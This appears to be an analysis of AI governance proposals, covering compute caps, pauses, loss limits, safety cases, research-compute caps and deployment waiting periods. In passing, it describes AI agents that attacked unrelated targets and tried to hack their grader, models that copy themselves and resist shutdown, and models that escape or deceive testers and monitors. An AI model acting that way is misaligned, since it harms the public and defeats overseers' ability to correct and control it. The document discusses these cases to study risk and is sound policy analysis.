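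*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that current enhancements made after training improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. If a model without such enhancements became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, an enhanced one could become dangerous at as little as about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The article therefore suggests a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower threshold.

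Lowering a general compute cap reduces the risk of missing dangerous models but bans more harmless ones. This trade-off is especially bad for small specialised models, because a cap low enough to catch them would ban nearly all other models too. Regulators would do better to control the specialised models separately, for example through rules on biological data or on laboratories that make DNA to order.

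According to McCandlish, the recent Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because their trigger was set at 10^26 FLOP. Legislators can respond to a failure like this by lowering a reporting trigger, but lowering a training cap does nothing about a dangerous model that has already been trained.

### When a dangerous model already exists

A training cap cannot stop people from using a model that has already been trained. Governments would have to control inference to do that, and existing laws offer little precedent. According to *Beyond Training*, every existing compute threshold attaches duties only to training.

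In *The Closing Window*, Barnett explains why inference is much harder to control than training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which are difficult to hide, but the trained model can run on just a few. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on one that small. Governments would therefore have to find and monitor far more computers. They would also have to detect forbidden work, such as weapons development, or confirm that each chip was running only approved models.

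Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even a government that had deleted every copy could not prove to a rival that none remained. Developers train a large model as many copies on different chips and save it repeatedly as they go. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a complete copy fits on a portable drive. Someone might also extract the parameters by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, which Barnett points out would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

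Barnett says that finding a dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring the developer's inference and watching for stolen copies. These measures could begin too late. Authorities might still stop the model from spreading further if it had reached only a small group, but if anyone had posted it publicly, stopping people from running it could be effectively impossible.

A model that could do AI research would be even harder to contain, because it would find better training methods through inference alone, and rules that rely on interviewing human researchers would miss its work. A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down would also be harder to contain, because it might keep running without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a model, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses to disable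 electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

Barnett assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, so his plan would let people keep using them. A government that thought Mythos Preview was catastrophically dangerous would already have to regulate inference. Anthropic kept the model from the public by limiting access, though no compute threshold required this.

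### Licensing below a ban

Because no forecast gives a reliable number, many proposals set two compute thresholds. Developers need permission to train above the lower one and may not train above the higher one. Scholefield and colleagues found several versions of this design, including one by Tolga Bilge that would stop private development at 10^23 FLOP, let a joint international laboratory continue beyond that, and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their levels by risk instead of compute. An international laboratory would develop models above the "tolerable" level, and nobody could develop models above the "unacceptable" level until adequate safety measures existed.

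These designs use two compute thresholds to divide possible training runs into three ranges. Below the lower threshold, the regulator assumes that no model can be dangerous, so no inspection is needed. Between the thresholds, a model might be dangerous, but inspectors can find out in time to stop it. Above the higher threshold, inspection is not enough, because either the danger is too likely or the tests are too weak.

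Inspectors would keep newly discovered methods out of the training runs they monitor, but someone could use one in a run below MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which would not be monitored. So in addition to its bet on 10^24 FLOP, MIRI is betting that even illegal research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train superintelligence.

The hundredfold gap between MIRI's numbers provides some protection against better training methods. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins. The compute needed to train that model will drop below the level where monitoring starts in about 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year. But well before then, a developer could legally train the dangerous model inside the monitored range, and safety would depend entirely on the inspectors.

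The weakest assumption is that inspectors could identify dangerous systems. They could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if they saw a dangerous ability emerge. But abilities can appear suddenly, and some may appear only after later training or with better tools. Scholefield and colleagues call model testing an immature science, and the UK's AI safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

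While testing remains this weak, the effect of the rules in the middle range depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove that a model is safe, few could get permission, and the ban would in effect begin at the lower threshold. If inspectors must instead prove that a model is dangerous, most runs would go ahead, and the licence would be little more than a reporting duty.

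Letting an international laboratory train models that companies may not avoids some of this difficulty, since one closely watched institution is easier to inspect than many competing firms. But the laboratory would work in the range where dangerous models are most likely. If it trained one, its member governments would face the problem Barnett describes, and would have to keep the model secure and convince one another that nobody had copied it.

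## Choosing a number when nobody knows where danger begins

A regime that stops only dangerous AI systems needs a compute threshold above which training is banned, however good its inspectors are, but forecasts of where danger begins differ by many powers of ten. MIRI sees this uncertainty as a reason to stop. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff with almost no idea how far away it is, and concludes that "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes".

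### The fog argument

Written out, the reasoning has five steps:

1. With given methods, there is some amount of training compute at which a model becomes unacceptably dangerous.
2. Nobody knows that amount, and nobody has a reliable way to predict it.
3. A developer who trains past it may be unable to undo the mistake, because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists.
4. Setting the limit too low is also costly, since the world loses the benefits of better models, but governments can correct that mistake by raising the limit later.
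5. Governments should therefore set a conservative limit now instead of waiting for clearer signs of danger.

The argument depends on a real chance that danger is close, not just on ignorance of where it begins. A driver who thought a cliff could be anywhere in the next thousand miles could safely drive another hundred yards. MIRI offers some evidence that danger may be close. OpenAI has said that it plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and there are anecdotal reports that models already speed up development inside AI companies. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors.

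The argument also assumes that stopping will do some good, as it does for a driver in fog who can get out and look or wait for the fog to lift. If researchers learned nothing during a halt, governments would face the same choice when it ended. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

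### A simple model of the choice

A simple model of the decision, with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on each premise. Suppose each tenfold increase in a training cap brings a benefit b, and crossing the point where danger begins causes a harm K. The government's belief about where that point lies is a bell curve over powers of ten, centred on 10^28 FLOP. The curve is cut off below 10^26 because the model assumes runs up to that size are safe.

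The spread of the curve (its standard deviation) represents the government's uncertainty. With a spread of 1.5 powers of ten, the government sees about a three-quarters chance that danger begins between 10^26.5 and 10^29.5. With a spread of 0.75, it still expects danger to begin around 10^28 but thinks danger is much less likely to begin near 10^26.

The government should keep raising the cap while the next small increase brings more benefit than expected harm. If the cap is 10^x FLOP, it should stop where

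K × h(x) = b, with h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))

Here f(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and F(x) is the share of the full curve's area that lies below x. Together they give the hazard rate h(x), which is the chance per power of ten that danger begins just above x, given that it has not begun by x.

| Harm of crossing the onset | Spread (powers of ten) | Hazard rate at 10^26 | Where the cap stops |
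| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20b | 1.5 | 12% | 10^26 |
| 20b | 0.75 | 1.5% | 10^26.4, or 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 5b | 1.5 | 12% | 10^26.55, or 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 5b | 0.75 | 1.5% | 10^26.9, or 8 × 10^26 |

With a harm of 20b and the wide spread, raising the cap by a tenth of a power of ten, or about 26%, brings a benefit of 0.1b. It also brings a 1.2% chance of crossing the onset of danger, for an expected harm of 0.24b. The expected harm is more than twice the benefit, so the cap stays at 10^26.

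With the narrow spread, the same increase has a 0.15% chance of crossing the onset. The expected harm is 0.03b, so the government accepts the increase. The hazard rate grows as the cap approaches 10^28 and reaches 5% at about 10^26.4, where the expected harm of a further increase equals its benefit.

If the harm is only 5b, the government can accept a hazard rate of up to 20%, and the cap can rise to 10^26.55 even with the wide spread. A government that did not update its beliefs as it raised the cap would go on to about 10^26.7. That is too high, because reaching 10^26.5 safely rules out every onset below that point and makes an onset just above it more likely.

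So two governments can both expect danger to begin at a hundred times today's frontier, yet only the less certain one should stop now. Greater uncertainty lowers the cap because it makes a nearby onset more likely. But if the spread exceeded about 14 powers of ten, much of the curve would lie at amounts of compute nobody will ever use, so a government facing a harm of 20b could start raising the cap again.

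The harm from crossing the onset, K, can matter even more. The cap stays at 10^26 whenever K is more than about 8 times b with the wide spread, or about 66 times b with the narrow one. If crossing the onset would probably cause human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, K is surely far above both figures, so anyone who agrees with them has little reason to argue about the spread.

The bell curve assumes that today's methods would produce a dangerous model with enough compute, which some people doubt. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that these methods never would should cut the hazard rate by 60%. With a harm of 20b and the wide spread, the expected harm of going beyond 10^26 would then fall from 2.4b to 0.96b per power of ten, just below the benefit.

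### Why go below the frontier?

In this model, the cap never falls below 10^26, however large K is, because runs up to that size are assumed to be safe. Uncertainty about where danger begins can therefore justify stopping at that size. MIRI argues directly from that uncertainty to a threshold "far lower than today's frontier models", but a threshold that low needs a further reason.

One such reason is that methods will improve. The model measures compute by what it can achieve with today's methods, so the cap has to fall as they get better. A threefold gain each year would use up the extra room that the narrow spread allowed with a harm of 20b in about nine months, and after a year the cap would have to be about 7.7 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly as a buffer against this progress, some of which would happen before their treaty took effect.

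They also point to arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. MIRI's cap is milder in one respect, since countries could keep using their existing models.

The other reason to set the cap below the frontier is doubt that present models are safe. Without the cut-off at 10^26, the wide curve gives about a 9% chance that danger begins below the frontier. With a harm of 20b, the cap is then 10^25.2, or 1.7 × 10^25, and threefold yearly progress would lower it to 10^24 in about 2.6 years. The two reasons together could therefore justify a cap as low as MIRI's, but because the inputs are invented, the match is not evidence for 10^24 in particular.

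In the Hugging Face incident, according to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On this account, the agents had the wrong aims but could not yet cause a catastrophe. This is better evidence that danger begins just above the compute level of today's most advanced models than that it begins below it.

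### No catastrophe so far

An obvious objection to such a low cap is that much larger training runs have already taken place without a catastrophe. Perhaps any run should be legal if it uses less effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) than those did. The objection also applies to the limit of 16 H100 chips on unmonitored clusters. If the largest run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 2,000 years to match it. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would need about 50 years, so a treaty meant to last 50 years could allow clusters four times as large.

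The principle is sound, and the model above also uses it. But the calculation allows for only a tenfold improvement in methods over 50 years. If methods improved threefold a year, they would get that much better in about two years. If MIRI's restrictions on research worked almost perfectly, the objection would be largely right and 10^24 would be lower than necessary. The cap is set that low partly in case the restrictions fail.

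The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a government initially thought there was a 9% chance that existing models were dangerous, and that dangerous models would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by now. The lack of one should lower its estimate from 9% to about 5%. The estimate should fall less if the government thinks dangerous models are more likely to do their harm later, for instance once criminals have learned to use them.

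### The cost of delay

Waiting means that people die who might have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier warnings about superintelligence, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

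People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom argues that the greatest benefit of AI comes after the danger onset. If he is right, the fog argument is wrong about what crossing the onset would do, because the model above assumes that benefits come only before it and that crossing it brings only harm. He calculates that at a 20% risk, launching superintelligence gives people an expected 1,120 more years of life instead of 40, so crossing the onset would benefit them on average.

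Bostrom does not conclude that developers should launch as soon as they can, because waiting may reduce the risk. If safety work removes a fixed share g of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If t is negative, waiting does not help. These delays come from putting sample values into the formula:

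| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety improves very slowly, and little waiting is needed if it improves quickly. Delays of more than ten years make sense here only when the initial risk is very high. The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind could last for decades.

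Bostrom would also pause later, once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence, because safety research should go fastest when they can study the real thing. The paper's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. A training cap at today's frontier would stop them well before they reached it.

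This disagreement is about when the danger arises. In Bostrom's formulas, the catastrophe happens at launch, so researchers can build a dangerous system and study it before launching it. Scher and colleagues think governments must stop AI development before anyone trains such a system. If the system could escape or deceive its testers, there might be no safe time for Bostrom's pause.

A pause can also come too early. Bostrom warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn about later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. That weakens the objection to pausing in 2026, although researchers might learn still more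 from better models.

Critics object more to what Bostrom counts than to the arithmetic. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the analysis leaves out future generations and that most people would refuse such a gamble. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's rule also has the awkward result that killing 96% of humanity for certain would be acceptable if the rest could then live for 1,400 years, because a footnote allows p to mean the expected share of people killed.

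In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that counting only existing people is not necessarily the correct view, though it may be part of a more plausible one. The paper says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

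Counting future people makes a long delay easier to justify, but doesn't justify it automatically. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with those threats. If another year of safety work would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to 9.5%, while other threats carry a 0.1% risk each year, waiting is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once a year of safety work removes less than about 0.1 percentage points of AI risk.

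### Rivals that keep going

The fog argument applies to a single driver, but several countries and companies are developing AI. This is part of why Amodei considers a pause infeasible as well as undesirable. Scher and colleagues agree that one country would gain little by stopping alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

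The model can include a rival. With a harm of 20b and the wide spread, going beyond 10^26 has an expected harm of 2.4b per power of ten. If a rival has a probability q of going through the same range of compute anyway, stopping prevents only a share 1 − q of that harm. The harm prevented still exceeds the lost benefit as long as q is below about 58%.

That calculation leaves out the danger of letting an authoritarian rival take the lead, which worries Amodei, and the chance that one country's pause would persuade another to stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on that chance in a reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international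 slowdown. In Lifland's view, the United States should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

Such a pause may be easier within the US than Amodei suggests. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already, with little preparation, impose a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Getting China to join is much harder. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also warns that international restraint could concentrate power, and that badly judged restraint could help authoritarian regimes gain ground.

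The dispute stems from a disagreement about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland expects safety to require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, which would probably make an international agreement necessary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic view without really arguing for it. But Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, so neither treats competition with China as a reason to go at full speed.

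Amodei hopes that slowing down would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. In the model, speed makes no difference by itself, because slower development still passes the point where danger begins. Slowing down helps only if people use the time to make passing that point less likely or less harmful.

The steps taken so far would not gain much time. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has delayed a training run. Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model for AI research, would gain more time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, which Lifland thinks would delay the full automation of AI research by about two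 weeks if the company kept it up. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by about two months. These estimates are uncertain and come from the group's own model, but they suggest that Amodei's measures would fall well short of the year or two he hopes for.

### Evidence that would separate the two aims

Evidence that danger begins far above the frontier would justify raising a danger-only limit but would not change a freeze. If the centre of the bell curve moved from 10^28 to 10^30, a danger-only cap with a harm of 20b could rise to 10^27.2 with the wide spread or 10^28.4 with the narrow one.

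A safe training run is not enough to move the central estimate of where danger begins. It shows that danger did not begin below that run's level of compute, but the next increase may be riskier than the last. A regulator would need evidence about larger runs, such as dangerous abilities that grew slowly and predictably across several model sizes while methods stayed the same.

Proven ways to contain or shut down a dangerous model would also help by reducing the harm. With the wide spread, reducing the harm from 20b to 5b would raise the danger-only cap from 10^26 to 10^26.55.

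Evidence that existing models were already dangerous would lower a compute cap meant to stop only dangerous systems, but not one meant to halt AI progress. Evidence that each new generation of models put many more people out of work would mainly strengthen the case for halting progress.

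## Limiting something other than training compute

A government can also try to slow AI progress without stopping it, which people in AI policy call "pacing". The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a chosen level of capability. A slowdown succeeds if that level arrives later than it otherwise would have and people make good use of the extra time. Nobody can observe when it would otherwise have arrived, so any estimate of the time gained has to come from a model of AI progress.

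Pacing AI appeals to many people who reject a halt. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Amodei, who opposes a pause, also wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pausing AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. A government that paced AI could instead speed up when security was good and slow down when institutions were struggling, Leicht thinks, but nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

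The AI Futures Project argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

A cap on training compute can slow AI progress or stop it. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a cap at today's frontier would let capabilities keep rising at a little over half their usual speed, because methods would keep improving. Alternatives to a training cap limit a model's skill at predicting text, its tested abilities, the compute a company uses for research, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.

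### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits to how well their models predict text. One measure of this is pretraining loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the pretrained model gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the next token a probability of one half, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

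Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, new abilities should come mainly from better prediction, and loss would be a natural scale for comparing developers. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI published its own figures with the essay, in which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

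Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone could be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be.

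OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this proposal on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they do not specify a level, an inspector or a penalty.

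They would also need to say which people they mean. If the comparison included people working with AI tools, each better model would raise the human standard and so loosen the limit on the next model.

These proposals aim to stop only models that people cannot oversee, so they have the same problem as a danger-only training cap: nobody knows which number corresponds to danger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

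An advantage of a loss limit over a cap on training compute is that a regulator would have less need to keep tightening the number. Better pretraining methods undermine a compute cap, but they would mostly bring developers to a loss limit sooner, because they lower the loss.

Kaplan's reply, however, is mainly about better post-training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which show OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

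| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A limit meant to stop only dangerous systems needs the upper bound, because the regulator wants to know that a permitted model is not too capable.

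Capability can rise for years while loss barely changes. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

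Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a loss limit would leave alone. The study used 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

score = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the score is on Epoch AI's index. The constant c, which came out at 6.9 points a year, measures how fast models improve while their loss stays the same. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). At those rates, a gain of 20 points would take a year and a half without a limit and almost three years with one.

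Ivanov treats this estimate as the most that a loss limit could slow progress, and is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' closed models. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. Even the estimated slowdown is about the same as a cap on training compute at the frontier would bring, which is useful for slowing progress but far from enough to halt it.

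Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could manipulate the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

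Even honest developers would need a common way of measuring loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104, but the first company cuts the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 160. Their losses per token are then 0.80 and 0.65. If training had to stop once loss fell to 0.70 per token, only the second company would have to stop. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would be easy, and Ivanov's study did adjust for it. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

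Finally, Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make the permitted models less safe. A training cap that counts post-training compute would not create this incentive, and Pachocki's "other measurements" might reduce it, depending on what they were.

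### Tested capability and safety cases

A limit could instead depend on what a finished model can do. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that outsiders cannot use.

In most versions of this idea, a developer whose model reaches the limit must produce a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe. For a model that is good at hacking, the developer might argue that it cannot break into well-defended systems, that filters block harmful requests, or that monitors would catch the model if it tried to escape. Each claim would need evidence, such as test results.

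Under the policy Westover (2026) describes in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing, until it had addressed their concerns. This is the most direct way to stop only dangerous systems, because a harmless model can go ahead however much compute it took, which also makes the policy useless for halting AI progress altogether.

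Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks safety cases are the wrong way to slow AI at present. One main reason is that they act too late and cover too little. AI development should slow well before it becomes dangerous, because the means of slowing it may be weaker than expected. A company can also do harm without deploying or even building a dangerous model, if thieves steal the training methods it has discovered.

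The other reason is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without clear principles, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expects that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval.

Strict auditors could instead reject every inadequate argument, which would halt dangerous models completely. Westover's prediction about what auditors would do under pressure seems reasonable for an industry in which each month of delay is so expensive.

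Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, nevertheless supports giving the government power to block releases and internal training, as Amodei proposes. Lifland expects the government's decisions to be contentious but thinks giving it this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

Research would also continue while a model waited for approval. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that any limit on the models a company may train has this weakness, because better methods keep accumulating. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year hold, the first training run afterward would achieve as much as a run six times larger would have before the hold. Stein-Perlman adds that if China stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

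### Caps on compute for AI research

A government could slow the research itself by limiting the compute a company devotes to it. The most complete proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable and move the rest to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

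The company would log every job on its chips and sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, experimenting with methods and data, generating or filtering training data, and running AI models internally to help with any of these. Conversations with customers also count if the company later trains on them. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

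In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so they would use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as MIRI's agreement.

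This cap limits a company's total research compute rather than the size of each training run. Suppose a company can use 10^28 FLOP in a year. A training cap of 10^26 would let it use all of that on a hundred runs of the maximum size. A 15% research cap would allow only 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total, but the company could put it all into one run fifteen times larger than the training cap permits. A research cap is therefore a poor way to keep anyone from training a dangerous model soon, though it would probably slow the discovery of better methods more than a training cap would.

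It would still not slow all research equally, because a company with a smaller allowance would favour the many experiments that take little compute.

A percentage cap also loosens as a company's total compute grows. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 15% would keep less than a quarter of its research compute. If its total compute then doubled every year, its research compute would return to the old amount in a little over two years without breaking the cap. Lowering the percentage over time would prevent this, and at close to 0% the cap would amount to a freeze.

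Shifting compute to serving customers could be counterproductive for a government worried about jobs. The extra chips would make existing models cheaper and easier to get, so employers might automate work sooner even as new models arrived later.

Sorting jobs is the weakest part. Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define capabilities work precisely, and research on monitoring a model or fixing its errors can also make it more capable. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, which protects the cap but discourages some useful safety research. In a supplement, they say the basic accounting could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

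### Waiting periods

A company's newest model may be its best research tool, so delaying the model's use in research is another way to slow progress. Under Amodei's proposal, significantly more capable frontier models would be subject to a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to speed up calculations on their chips, so a ban on all AI help with research would stop much ordinary work. The waiting period allows this help, but only from older models.

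A simple calculation shows when this would matter. If the waiting period is shorter than the time it takes to build the next model, then

delay per model = waiting period × (1 − old research speed / new research speed)

Suppose a company must wait two months before using a new model that would double the speed of its research. During the wait, it gets half as much done as it would with the model, so the next model arrives one month late. After five such models, the company is five months behind. If each model sped up research by only 10%, the delay would be under a week per model. A waiting period therefore delays progress more as AI contributes more to research.

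The two-month estimate for the 60 to 90 days comes from Lifland's more detailed model and refers to the delay to a superhuman AI researcher, which would match the best people in the field. The delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14 days that Anthropic is trying would delay this second milestone by about four weeks if the company kept up the practice.

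These figures are medians of wide distributions and assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

The effect of a deployment lag also depends on who has to wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes rules that cover only a company's internal use from rules that also cover outside users. Under an internal-only rule, a rival could buy access to the new model and immediately use it for its own research.

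The post judges research-compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. It recommends using both if politically feasible, since the cap would slow progress immediately and the waiting period would have longer-term benefits. It also considers a fixed ceiling, which would permanently bar models above a chosen capability level from working on AI research. This ceiling would not expire after 90 days, but someone would have to decide where to set it.

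Waiting periods depend on the same accounts as a research cap. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around nearly any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run shows that a delay's commercial cost is a poor measure of the slowdown it produces. According to Lotz, Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, however, estimates that the resulting slowdown was only two or three days. The delay did give Anthropic time for its stated purpose, mainly protecting the model's parameters against theft and improving its alignment training.

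### Bills that would slow AI

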